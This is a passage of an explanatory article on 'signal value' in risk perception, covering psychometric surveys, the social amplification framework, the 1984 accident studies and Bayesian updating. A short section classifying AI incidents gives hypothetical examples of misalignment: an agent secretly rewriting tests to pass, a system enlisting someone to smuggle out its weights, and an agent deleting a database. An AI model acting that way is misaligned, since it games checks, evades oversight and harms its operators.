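# Signal value: how accidents, attacks and AI incidents are judged by what they portend

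## How people judge risks, and how reactions to an event spread

An event's signal value is how much people take it to reveal about future harm of the same or a worse kind. The term comes from research on risk perception, in which psychologists and other social scientists study how people judge dangers and why the public and technical experts so often disagree about them. An accident that kills nobody can have high signal value if people conclude that a technology is poorly controlled, and their reaction can then cost a company or an industry far more than the accident did. Most of the evidence comes from older hazards such as nuclear reactors and chemicals, so applying it to artificial intelligence (AI) takes some care.

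The idea of signal value draws on two lines of research. In the 1970s psychologists began to measure what makes one hazard seem riskier than another, and in 1988 a larger group tried to explain how reactions to a single event spread through a society.

### Measuring perceived risk

Risk analysts usually define risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the harm. By that definition, a machine that kills one person every year and a plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing a thousand people carry the same risk of one expected death a year. Most people do not treat the two alike. Researchers use the psychometric method to find out what else people take into account. They ask people to score many hazards on many qualities, then look for patterns in the scores.

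Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the original survey in 1978. Their participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon, together with their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with few changes and describe the procedure in detail. Participants get a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. Thinking only of the risk of dying, they put the items in order, give the least risky one a score of 10 and score the others in proportion, so that a 20 means twice as risky. (Some participants do the same for benefits instead.) Everyone then rates all 30 items on nine seven-point scales:

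- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far skill or care can prevent serious harm
- how new the risk is
- whether it kills people singly or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how four groups ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The groups were members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a community service club called the Active Club, and experts in risk assessment. League members and students ranked nuclear power first, the Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays as riskier than any of the lay groups did. The rankings are perhaps best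 known from Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), published in *Science*.

The experts and the public were to some extent answering different questions, so their disagreement doesn't show that the public was ignorant of the facts. For 25 of the 30 items, the researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths. The experts' risk scores followed those estimates very closely, with a correlation of 0.92, so to them "risk" more or less meant annual deaths. The lay groups' scores followed the estimates only moderately (0.50 to 0.62), so they also reflected something besides the average death toll.

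Part of the explanation was how many deaths people expected in a very bad year. The researchers also asked participants how many times more deaths a disastrous year would bring than an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter gave answers that implied 100,000 or more. The official Reactor Safety Study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in the coming year. The study's death toll excludes later deaths, such as those from cancer, so the estimates are not quite comparable. Disaster potential plays little part in most of the other hazards on the list, though, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

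The nine qualities account for much of the rest. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein could predict the risk scores of League members and students almost perfectly from how much people dreaded a hazard, how deadly they thought a mishap would be, and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years. The experts' scores were not related to any of the nine qualities.

### Dread risk and unknown risk

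Many of the nine scales overlap. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the more involuntary a hazard seemed, the less people thought they could control it, and hazards that seemed obscure to the people exposed also tended to seem less well known to science. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that exploits this kind of overlap. It looks for a small number of underlying scores from which one can roughly reconstruct all the original ratings. With two factors the reconstruction looks like this, counting each rating from the average for its scale:

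rating of hazard *h* on scale *j* ≈ (*a<sub>j</sub>* × *D<sub>h</sub>*) + (*b<sub>j</sub>* × *U<sub>h</sub>*)

Here *D<sub>h</sub>* and *U<sub>h</sub>* are the hazard's two scores, and the weights *a<sub>j</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* measure how strongly the scale is related to each factor. The 1979 study found that two factors were enough and looked the same in all four groups.

Researchers choose the factors' names after seeing which qualities cluster together. They call one factor dread risk, which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfairly distributed. The other is unknown risk, which covers hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science. The boundary between the two has moved a little, since involuntariness went with unknown risk in the 1978 survey but contributed more to dread in the later replication.

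That replication took place online in August 2013 with 75 American adults, of whom only 33 scored risk. Even so, their ordering of the hazards correlated 0.83 with the 1978 ordering. Handguns now came first and nuclear power second. Some of the average ratings from Fox-Glassman and Weber give a feel for what the factors pick up:

| Hazard | Perceived risk (least risky item = 10) | Control (1 = uncontrollable) | Deaths at once (7 = catastrophic) | Dread (7 = most dreaded) | Known to science (7 = not known) |
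|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.92 | 4.04 | 4.36 | 1.97 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.19 | 5.97 | 5.28 | 2.47 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 4.41 | 4.10 | 2.56 | 2.15 |
| X-rays | 20 | 3.52 | 2.01 | 2.49 | 2.32 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, and participants thought science understood the two about equally well. They differ in dread, lack of control and the prospect of many deaths at once, which fits the replication's finding that dread risk now matters more than it did in 1978. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that most radiation experts still rate nuclear power as less risky than the public does, and medical X-rays as more risky. The two factors do not fully explain how people judge risk, since participants rated handguns as fairly controllable and very well understood but still put them at the top of the risk ranking.

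These surveys had small samples, and their averages hide considerable disagreement among participants. On a scale of agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the 2013 participants scored only 0.37 on perceived risk, compared with 0.50 for the more uniform group of 1978.

### How a reaction spreads

A survey of this kind records how people regard a hazard in general, such as their dread of nuclear power. It cannot show how reporters, regulators and neighbours react to a leak, and to one another, in the weeks that follow. In *The social amplification of risk* (1992), Renn and colleagues made the related complaint that psychological studies do not explain why people attend to some characteristics of a risk and ignore others, and that they leave out social and cultural differences.

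Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) had proposed a framework to fill the gap, in a paper also called *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They use the term for the process through which media, institutions, groups and individuals strengthen or weaken the public response to a risk event. They borrowed the idea from communications theory, in which a transmitter takes in a signal, strengthens some parts, weakens or drops others, and passes on a new version.

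The process starts with a risk event that makes a hazard visible, such as an accident, a routine release, a discovery of pollution or a published report of exposure. Information about the event then passes through "amplification stations": the scientists who assess the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and colleagues. Each station filters and interprets the information before passing it on. This filtering can begin with the risk assessment itself. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency, under pressure over contaminated food and groundwater, concentrated its assessment of the fumigant ethylene dibromide on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was another significant source. Reporters and politicians therefore heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not from air.

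Kasperson and colleagues divide amplification into two stages. In the first, the transfer of information, they expect four things to matter:

- the sheer volume of coverage
- how far experts dispute the facts
- how dramatic the reports are
- what symbols the words carry (the word "nuclear" may call up a mushroom cloud)

The amount of media coverage can affect how people judge a risk even when the coverage is accurate and balanced, because repeated stories keep attention on one danger and remind people of earlier accidents. Public disputes among experts may also lead people to doubt that anyone understands the hazard.

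In the second stage, people and institutions interpret the information and respond to it. In one of the four suggested pathways, signal value, people examine the event for what it implies about future harm. Psychologists have also tested this tendency in experiments. The other three pathways are easy to confuse with signal value.

- **Heuristics and values** are the mental shortcuts and priorities that people bring to any risk at all, whereas signal value depends on what they infer from a particular event.
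- **Social group relationships** come into play when a risk becomes a cause for a political or social group, and members may then take the group's side whatever they would have concluded from the event alone.
- **Stigma** is a negative image that clings to a place, product or technology, and it leads people to avoid the thing without necessarily making any forecast about the next accident.

Stigma can outlast the event that produced it. The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote about stigma as it affects people, and Kasperson and colleagues extended the idea to environments such as Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State notorious for its buried chemical waste. They thought the economic effects could be serious, but left open how strongly people avoid such places and for how long. In practice the pathways probably mix. An event that people read as a warning could leave a stigma, which could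 then affect how they read the next event.

### Ripples and attenuation

Responses to an event have consequences of their own, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to the ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. The ripples reach the direct victims first, then the company or agency responsible, then the rest of its industry, and sometimes other technologies. The effects include lost sales, new regulation, higher insurance costs and falling trust. Their stock example is the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but their example of a cheese recall shows the mechanism just as well. Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. French producers of the cheese were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption, including that of their own product, then fell by more than 25 percent.

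Ripple effects can also change the physical danger. If residents respond to an accident at a waste site by blocking the road to it, the blockade may make another accident more likely. But public alarm can also lead to repairs and better rules that reduce the risk.

The same process can weaken a response. The framework's term for this is attenuation, and its examples include indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and the carcinogenic aflatoxins in peanut butter, all well-documented hazards that drew relatively little public interest. Some attenuation is necessary, because nobody could get through a day while worrying about every danger in it. But it also means people may fail to act against something that kills many of them.

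The framework's creators called it "fledgling" and did not claim that it could predict which events would cause an uproar. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, describe it as an umbrella for bringing together social, psychological and cultural theories of risk, a more modest role than that of a theory. It has spread well beyond its original subjects. Breakwell (2014), for example, uses the 2008 financial crisis to illustrate it in *Social amplification, social representations and identity processes*. Its critics include Bearth and Siegrist (2021), who, in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question its normative assumptions about trust.

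### Three kinds of AI incident

None of the early surveys included AI. Applying these ideas to AI incidents requires some way of sorting them, because a mistake, a crime and a system that doesn't follow its instructions may suggest quite different things about the future.

An AI failure is unintended harm from an AI system that does its task badly, as when a hospital scheduling system misreads dates and cancels urgent operations. AI misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, as when a fraudster clones a manager's voice and talks an employee into transferring money. In a misalignment incident, an AI system competently pursues something its developers and users did not want. For example, a programming agent asked to make software pass its tests might secretly rewrite the tests.

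Google DeepMind researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They separate misuse, misalignment and "mistakes", their nearest term for AI failure, and add a fourth area for harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems. They class a harm as misalignment rather than a mistake if the system knew it was causing harm its developer did not intend. They acknowledge that they use "knowing" very broadly, to include even an "instinctive" bias picked up in training. Whether a system acted competently is somewhat easier to judge from outside than whether it knew, though not always easy.

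Real events can fit more than one kind. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. An event's kind may also be unclear at first. If an AI agent deletes a company's database, early reports may not establish whether it misunderstood an instruction or was removing an obstacle to a goal of its own, but people will form a view of the event anyway.

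## What signal value is, and the experiments that measured it

In the early 1980s, most formal proposals for weighing accidents counted only deaths. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that no adjustment could fix those proposals. The idea of signal value came out of their objections.

### One large accident or many small ones

Suppose a safety agency can prevent either one accident that kills 100 people or 100 accidents that kill one person each. Both options save the same number of lives, so the agency has to decide whether the size of an accident matters in itself. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that safety budgets are limited, so an agency that gives extra weight to large accidents will leave people more exposed to small ones.

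Most of the proposals took the same mathematical form. They set the cost to society of an accident that kills *N* people at

*C*(*N*) = *k* × *N*<sup>α</sup>

where *k* is a constant that fixes the units and the exponent α (alpha) determines how fast the cost grows with the death toll. With *k* set to 1, the agency's choice comes out like this:

| Exponent α | One accident killing 100 | 100 accidents killing one each |
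|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 251 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |

An exponent α of 1 gives every death the same weight, however many others happen at the same moment. The common view was that α should be higher than 1, because a single disaster seems worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. A practical argument for this view is that a disaster can overwhelm the local hospitals, or kill so many people in one town that it never recovers.

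There are also arguments for an exponent below 1. People's distress may grow more slowly than the death toll, so that the second hundred deaths add less distress than the first hundred. A concern for fairness can also support an exponent below 1. Suppose one hazard will certainly kill one of two workers, while another has an even chance of killing both or neither. Someone who wants the two workers to share the same fate will prefer the second hazard. Its expected harm is half of 2<sup>α</sup>, which is less than the harm of one certain death only if α is below 1.

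Following the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, Slovic and colleagues separate the personal impact of a fatal accident from its societal impact. The personal impact is the pain, grief and hardship of the victims and the people close to them. The societal impact is the public distress and the political, social and economic turmoil that may follow. The formula was supposed to capture only the societal impact, and the dispute over α was about how to predict it.

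### Why no exponent works

Any formula based on *N* alone gives the same result for two accidents with the same death toll, whatever caused them. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island killed no one immediately, and the expected number of later cancer deaths was close to zero, but it badly damaged the entire nuclear industry. With no deaths, *N* raised to any positive power is zero. Even if the accident eventually causes a few cancer deaths, the formula ranks it below every accident that kills more people, and raising α widens the gap.

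Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that there was too little justification for modeling an accident's societal impact as any function of *N*, the number of people killed. They thought such models failed partly because accidents are signals of future trouble.

They drew on the survey research about dread risk and unknown risk. A death toll might reflect some of the dread an event evokes, since people dread hazards that can kill many at once, but it doesn't show how well anyone understands the hazard. So the researchers guessed that the models were missing what people learn from an accident about possible future ones. On this view, a small accident can have a large social impact if it leads people to expect more accidents, or worse ones.

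The 1984 paper also reported studies of how people judge accidents more generally, because a defender of the formula could reply that Three Mile Island was a freak case, chosen for its drama.

### Three studies

In the first study, students chose between a safety rule that would save more lives on average and one that would prevent a large accident. Over 70 percent chose the rule that would save more lives.

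This is awkward for anyone who sets α well above 1. Suppose an agency must choose between a rule that prevents a single accident that would kill 100 people and a rule that prevents 150 separate deaths. With an α of 1.2, the agency puts the accident at 251 and the separate deaths at 150, so it prevents the accident and lets 50 more people die. Any α above about 1.09 leads to the same decision. Most of the students, given a similar choice, chose to save more lives.

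Their preference weakened when the researchers made the large accident's death toll uncertain, and support for preventing that accident rose from below 30 percent to about 43 percent. An exponent above 1 also penalises uncertainty, so the shift doesn't refute the formula by itself. With an α of 2, a certain toll of 100 deaths counts as 10,000, whereas an even chance of 0 or 200 deaths averages 20,000. But the shift suggests that people respond to how bad an accident could be as well as to its expected toll. That is closer to the idea of a signal, though the researchers didn't ask the students what either accident would reveal.

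In the second study, the researchers addressed that question directly by giving 21 women descriptions of ten imaginary mishaps, chosen so that the death toll would not indicate how much new information a mishap carried. Five arose from fairly familiar processes, while the other five might mean that a safety system had broken down or that similar mishaps would follow.

| Mishaps meant to reveal little | Deaths | Mishaps meant to reveal a lot | Deaths |
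|---|---|---|---|
| A bus skids on ice and leaves the road | 27 | A reactor core partly melts, with no radiation released outside the plant | 1 |
| A dam collapses | 40 | A well-known brand of food causes botulism | 2 |
| Two jumbo jets collide on a runway | 600 | The steering fails on a new model of car | 3 |
| A once-in-a-century flood | 2,700 | Workers in a genetic engineering laboratory catch a mysterious illness | 10 |
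| A meteorite hits a stadium | 4,000 | An engine falls off a jet during take-off | 300 |

The meteorite kills 4,000 people. Few events would be more shocking, but it gives a spectator no reason to expect another meteorite next week. The reactor accident kills one person, but it raises the possibility that other reactors have the same fault and that the next one to fail will not contain its radiation.

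The women rated how much suffering and grief each mishap would cause, how widely the public needed to hear about it, how much research should go into preventing a repeat, and how worried they would be in the days after. They also rated its "informativeness", meaning how much it told them about the danger of the activity that they might not have known. Their ratings of grief closely followed the number of deaths. Informativeness predicted the other ratings better than the number of deaths did, which seemed to matter rather little.

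Twenty-one people is a very small sample, and ten mishaps is also few. The two groups of mishaps differ in more than how informative they are. A company or a laboratory is responsible for most of the informative ones, whereas several of the less informative ones involve ice, floodwater or a meteorite. Some participants may have wanted more research on car steering than on meteorites simply because research can fix a car. Blame and preventability could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of information.

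People do take the number of deaths into account when they judge risk. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) reanalysed a classic set of ratings of whole hazards and found that perceived risk rose with expected deaths, although dread did not. The 21 women, though, were judging single events, and a single event's death toll may be a poor guide to what will happen next.

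The third study was larger and asked about a wider range of hazards. Seventy-eight students considered 30 hazards and rated how far an accident with each would serve as a warning to society that similar or more destructive accidents might follow. They also rated how serious the accident would be. The researchers then compared these ratings with each hazard's position on the two factors from the earlier surveys:

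| Signal value compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Dread risk | 0.58 |
| Unknown risk | 0.71 |
| Dread risk and unknown risk together | 0.92 |
| Seriousness of the accident | 0.94 |

The third figure follows from the first two. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so dread risk accounts for about 34 percent of the differences in signal value and unknown risk for about 50 percent. These shares add up if the two factors are uncorrelated, as they usually are in factor analysis. The total is 84 percent, and the square root of 0.84 is 0.92.

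Researchers can therefore predict fairly well how ominous people will find an accident from the hazard's position on the map of dread risk and unknown risk. Each factor adds information that the other lacks. Unknown risk has the higher correlation, but 30 hazards are too few to settle whether it matters more. By the standard formula, the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap a good deal, running from about 0.28 to 0.78 for dread risk and from about 0.47 to 0.85 for unknown risk.

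The correlation of 0.94 with seriousness is probably the least trustworthy result, though it looks like the strongest, because the same students gave both ratings. Someone who had just called an accident a grave warning could hardly then call it trivial, and some students may have taken "serious" to mean "ominous". To rule this out, separate groups would have to rate the warning and the seriousness. Better still, researchers could compare the ratings with something outside the questionnaire, such as the new regulations or lost sales that followed real accidents.

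All three studies used imaginary events, which participants read about without the reporting, rumour and official reassurance that surround a real one. The correlations in the third study also show only that hazards with high average scores on one measure tend to have high average scores on another. Individual students may have agreed with one another much less than a figure of 0.92 suggests.

Later surveys have repeated part of this work. *Risk Perception in Poland* describes comparisons in which people in Hungary, Norway and the United States rated the same hazards, and the factors were rather similar, though not identical. Along with the American replication of 2013, this is good evidence that the dread risk and unknown risk factors were not peculiar to Oregon in the 1970s. But these surveys only asked people to describe hazards, so they don't show whether the two factors would predict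 signal value elsewhere, as they did in 1984.

### Trains and cars

A map of 30 or 90 hazards gives railways only one or two points, which treats all railway accidents as alike. Kraus and Slovic (1988), in *Taxonomic Analysis of Perceived Risk*, examined perceived risk within a single technology. In one study they checked whether group averages misrepresented individuals. They found that the weight people gave to each quality of a risk varied between individuals and between hazards, but not enough to invalidate the earlier work.

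In the other study, they had people rate only railway hazards. These varied so much that people saw some as almost as serious as nuclear reactors. Slovic's 1987 article in *Science* describes the accidents, which differed in type of train, cargo, location and cause. Trains carrying hazardous chemicals had the highest signal value.

In a standard illustration, Kasperson and colleagues describe a train wreck as an accident that can kill many people but disturb society very little, because trains belong to a familiar and well-understood system. That may be true of an ordinary derailment, but it is less likely to be true when a tank car full of poisonous gas derails or when the railway's managers are already under suspicion. Between 1911 and 1914, the New York, New Haven & Hartford Railroad had a burst of wrecks while its questionable finances were coming to light. Trains were as familiar as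 ever, but newspaper readers could take each new wreck as further evidence about the people who ran the company.

Economists have reached a compatible conclusion with a different method. They measure the value of safety by asking how much people would pay for a small reduction in risk. *The Value of Road and Railway Safety* (Winslott Hiselius, 2003) gives the example of someone who would pay 130 Swedish kronor to reduce the chance of death by one in 100,000. Dividing the payment by the reduction gives 13 million kronor, and the average of such figures over everyone affected is the "value of a statistical life".

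The safety measures that the law requires on railways imply a higher value for preventing a death on a train than on a road. Winslott Hiselius looked for signs that the public shares this priority. She found theoretical reasons why the two values might differ, but the empirical studies did not confirm that the railway figure should be many times larger. Perceived risk seemed to vary at least as much between accidents within one form of transport as between forms. She therefore recommended that researchers look at types of accident as well as types of transport.

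That is roughly what we would expect if people care about what an accident reveals. But a survey about paying for a lower chance of death does not directly test signal value. A person may refuse to pay extra for safer trains and still be alarmed by a crash that exposes a cover-up.

Of the evidence here, only the work on car defects involves actual behaviour. In *Perception of Risk from Automobile Safety Defects*, Slovic, MacGregor and Kraus (1987) had people rate descriptions of the kinds of defects that force a manufacturer to recall its cars. Two factors again summarised the ratings, though they differed slightly from the usual pair. One was how uncontrollable the damage might be, which resembles dread, and the other was whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the defect.

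Foreseeability matters because it changes what people can infer from a defect. When nobody could have predicted that a part would crack, drivers learn mainly about that part, but if the company should have known, they may also wonder what else it has overlooked or chosen not to mention. A defect's position on the two factors was closely associated with how risky people thought the car was, whether they expected to buy from the same manufacturer again, and how many owners had actually brought their cars in for repair after a recall. The last association connects the ratings to something people did, though other things may explain it, such as how urgently the recall notice was worded.

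One of the defects was a fuel tank that could rupture in a collision and start a fire. Slovic's 1987 article reports that people saw it as more like a nuclear hazard than like the other defects. Ford had sold the Pinto with a similar problem, apparently because its cost-benefit analysis showed that a repair would cost far more than the injuries it would prevent. Slovic suggests that Ford could have learned from a study of perceptions that lawsuits and damage to its reputation would make the defect more costly than the analysis allowed for.

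### What the term covers

Early papers also call signal value "signal potential" or "informativeness". It is a property of events, because it depends on what an event seems to reveal, whereas dread risk and unknown risk are properties of hazards. People dread nuclear power whether or not anything has gone wrong this year, but signal value arises only when there is an accident, a leak or a report to interpret.

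Signal value also depends on what people conclude from an event, and they can be mistaken. An event may frighten a whole country and turn out to be a fluke. If nobody notices the clear warning in an event, its signal value is low even though it should have been high.

The word "reveal" implies a change of mind. Suppose someone expects a technology to kill two people a year, hears about an accident and now expects it to kill ten. The accident has raised that person's forecast by eight deaths a year. The same accident may not change the forecast of someone who already expected ten. The 1984 studies asked people to rate signal value directly, rather than comparing their forecasts before and after an event. This is simpler, but it relies on people knowing what has changed their minds.

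The two groups also answered slightly different questions. The 21 women rated whether a mishap gave them new information about the danger of an activity, which in principle could be good news. If a reactor's emergency systems work perfectly during an earthquake, people may learn that reactors are safer than they thought. The 78 students rated how far an accident would warn of similar or worse ones, which leaves out good news. The usual meaning of signal value is closer to the students' question.

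It is less clear what counts as future harm of "the same kind". In 1982 someone put poison in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. The psychologists Johnson and Tversky, whose work Slovic and colleagues discuss, noted that the poisonings seemed to make people afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of food, which would have been just as easy to tamper with. They suggested that people treat an event as a warning about whatever seems similar to it.

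Hazards can seem similar in this way and still be far apart on the map of dread risk and unknown risk. When Johnson and Tversky asked people to compare hazards directly, people judged homicide similar to war and terrorism, even though they gave it very different ratings on the usual scales. The two factors may therefore predict how ominous an accident will seem without predicting which other products or industries people will start to worry about.

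### The messages an event can carry

Two events can have equally high signal value for different reasons. In their 1988 paper Kasperson and colleagues list five events that might have high signal value, together with the message that people might take from each. In slightly shortened form they are:

| Event | Possible message |
|---|---|
| A report that chlorofluorocarbons are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared |
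| News that waste has spread beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control |
| A scientific dispute over whether a study of disease is valid | The experts do not understand the risk |
| Regulators or company officials resign on grounds of conscience | The managers are hiding the risk and cannot be trusted |
| Regulators announce that a contaminant in the water poses very little risk compared with other risks | The managers do not care who gets hurt, or do not understand how chemicals build up over time |

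None of these events is a fatal accident. Two are people disagreeing or leaving their jobs, and the last is an attempt to reassure. They are illustrations rather than survey results, so the paper does not establish how many people would interpret the events this way. They do show why a theory of signal value has to account for what people infer, since nothing in the regulators' announcement is alarming on its face.

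Some messages also have wider implications than others. When people first learn of a risk, as with the ozone layer, they have no earlier estimate to correct and may not know how bad the harm could become. If they already knew about a risk and now think it is larger than they had believed, the revision can be limited. For example, a new estimate of the cancer risk from one chemical need not change anyone's opinion of another.

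Some accidents suggest that the same thing will happen again. If the steering fails in a new model of car, all the other cars of that model may have the same fault. The obvious response is to find the fault and recall the cars, and people can stop worrying once the cars are repaired.

People draw wider conclusions from a failure of control. When waste escapes from a site, it suggests both that a barrier failed and that nobody was checking the barriers properly. People may then expect other kinds of accidents at the same site.

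The most far-reaching message is that the managers are dishonest. People then doubt the managers' past and future assurances, and every other message becomes harder to correct. A company can usually address fears of a repeat by publishing its inspection results, but people who think it lies will not believe the results.

An event can carry several of these messages at once, and a rating of its overall signal value doesn't distinguish them. In the ratings of the 30 hazards, two accidents with the same score could have worried the students for different reasons. The car-defect study comes closest to distinguishing the messages, since it separates the damage a defect might cause from whether the manufacturer should have foreseen it.

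### Deaths, vividness and coverage

Signal value is distinct from other things that make an event prominent. The ten mishaps show how it differs from the death toll, though a death toll much higher than people thought possible can also be informative. A dam collapse that killed 40 people would be a powerful signal if the dam's engineers had certified it the week before.

People can easily picture and remember a vivid event. Kasperson and colleagues cite the headline "Thousands Dead!" after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident as an example of dramatic reporting. They think it made the accident more memorable and the possible scale of a nuclear disaster easier to imagine. People who can easily picture a disaster may think it more likely, even if they have learned nothing new about its causes. Signal value involves an inference, such as "if this valve failed, the others might too". Evidence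 that the other valves have a different design ought to weaken that inference, but it would do little to erase a vivid image.

The meteorite is vivid, but people can learn little from it. Ozone depletion is not vivid, because the gas is invisible and the damage is slow, yet the first reports of it revealed a danger to the entire planet.

The amount of coverage is also different from signal value. Allan Mazur, a sociologist who studied the reporting on Love Canal and Three Mile Island, argued that the quantity of reporting helped to define the issues. Volume belongs to the first stage of amplification and signal value to the second, but the two often go together, because editors give more space to events that seem ominous and readers may assume that a story on every front page must be important. Even so, a count of news stories is a risky measure of signal value. A celebrity's car crash can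 fill the papers for a week without changing anyone's opinion of cars, while an engineer's resignation may get a paragraph in a trade journal and convince the few people who read it that a plant's safety records are false.

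## When it is reasonable to judge an event by what it portends

People who are alarmed by an accident that killed nobody may be drawing a sound conclusion about the future, or they may simply be frightened. The case for thinking that the conclusion can be sound goes like this:

1. An event matters partly for what it shows about future losses.
2. It shows more when people are unsure how often the technology fails.
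3. People are most unsure about this when the technology is new.
4. So a small accident in a new technology can rightly matter more than a large accident in a familiar one.

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, makes it possible to put numbers on these steps.

### A worked example

Suppose a country opens its first plant using a new technology. There is a 10 percent chance that the technology is badly controlled, which would mean a 2 percent chance of a serious failure each year. There is a 90 percent chance that it is well controlled, and then the yearly chance is only 0.1 percent. Before anything happens, the expected yearly risk is

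(0.10 × 2%) + (0.90 × 0.1%) = 0.29%

In its first year the plant has a serious failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the technology is badly controlled becomes

(0.10 × 0.02) / [(0.10 × 0.02) + (0.90 × 0.001)] = 0.0020 / 0.0029 ≈ 69%

After one failure, the expected risk for the following year is (0.69 × 2%) + (0.31 × 0.1%), or about 1.4 percent, nearly five times the earlier forecast.

Suppose an old technology has the same initial expected risk as the new plant, but engineers know from long records that it fails in 0.29 percent of years. If it fails this year, the forecast for next year is still 0.29 percent, because engineers already expected occasional failures at that rate.

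The result for the new plant depends on the starting probability:

| Chance of bad control before the failure | Chance after it | Expected yearly risk before | Expected yearly risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 17% | 0.12% | 0.42% |
| 10% | 69% | 0.29% | 1.41% |
| 50% | 95% | 1.05% | 1.91% |
| 90% | 99% | 1.81% | 1.99% |
| 100% | 100% | 2.00% | 2.00% |

In the top and bottom rows people are certain of the failure rate, and the failure changes nothing. In between, there is a simple formula for the change:

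increase in expected risk = variance of the possible rates / expected risk before the failure

The variance is the average squared distance of the possible rates from their mean, so it measures how unsure people are about the rate. For the new plant it is about 0.0000325. Dividing this by the mean, 0.0029, gives 0.0112, the rise of 1.12 percentage points from 0.29% to 1.41%.

In this example, a year without a failure changes the estimate much less than a failure does. It lowers the probability of bad control only from 10 percent to 9.8 percent, since even a badly controlled plant gets through most years safely. After one failure, it would take about 156 years without another to bring the probability back to 10 percent. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* describes simulations in which a community's fear rises quickly after a disaster and subsides slowly. Emotion may well explain that pattern,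 but a slow recovery is not in itself a sign of bad reasoning.

The calculation assumes that only two failure rates are possible, that the rate stays the same from year to year, that everyone hears about any serious failure, and that nobody fixes anything afterwards. The last assumption is perhaps the least realistic, because operators who find and fix the cause may bring the risk well below 1.4 percent.

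The 10 percent is also hard to defend for a technology with no track record. Some people conclude that this kind of reasoning suits only a narrow set of problems, such as gambling and insurance, though MacGillivray and Pidgeon (2017) criticise the general claim that decision theory applies to so few situations. The numbers here are invented to show how the reasoning works, and they don't measure how dangerous any real technology is.

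### Do the premises hold?

An accident does not cause the future losses it reveals. If the new plant is badly controlled, its neighbours were in more danger than they realised even before the accident. The news may even save lives, since someone can now repair the plant or close it. So the first premise is true if "matters" means that an event deserves attention and a response, but it would be a mistake to add the future deaths to the harm the accident did.

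The second premise needs a qualification. However unsure people are, they can learn from an event only if it is more likely under one condition than under the other. If well-controlled plants shut themselves down after false alarms just as often as badly controlled ones, such a shutdown leaves the chance of bad control at 10 percent. When a worker slips on the stairs at a nuclear power station, the accident involves an unfamiliar technology, but people learn almost nothing about the reactor from it. A small accident can be a warning of large ones only if they share a cause, such as poor maintenance.

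The risk of a new technology is usually more uncertain because the technology has a short record. If the plant in the example had run for 200 years without a serious failure (or 200 identical plants had run for one year each), a failure would raise the expected risk only from about 0.10 to 0.19 percent. But newness is only a rough guide to uncertainty. A new model of bus may consist entirely of parts that engineers have tested for decades, and an old technology can become uncertain again if its owners cut the maintenance budget, as newspaper readers may have suspected of the New Haven railroad.

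How much an event should change a forecast also depends on what the forecaster already knows. Residents who know little about a plant may be right to revise their forecast sharply after a failure, while the engineers who understand it may be equally right to leave theirs unchanged. Residents could adopt the engineers' forecast, but only if they have reason to trust the engineers, and the failure may have weakened that reason.

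The conclusion also depends on the stakes. Suppose the plant's failure killed one person, but failures of this sort kill 500 people on average. Expected deaths then rise from about 1.5 to about 7 a year, which adds about 112 deaths over the next 20 years if nobody acts. Suppose also that a train derails on the same day and kills 40 people, on a railway whose accident rate is well established. The derailment is the greater tragedy, but safety inspectors have more reason to focus on the plant. If such plant failures killed only 50 people on average, the extra expected deaths would come to about 11, and it would be hard to justify giving the plant more attention than the railway.

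### Selective reporting

The example assumes that people know how many plants there are and hear about every failure. In practice they mostly hear about the failures that reporters choose to cover.

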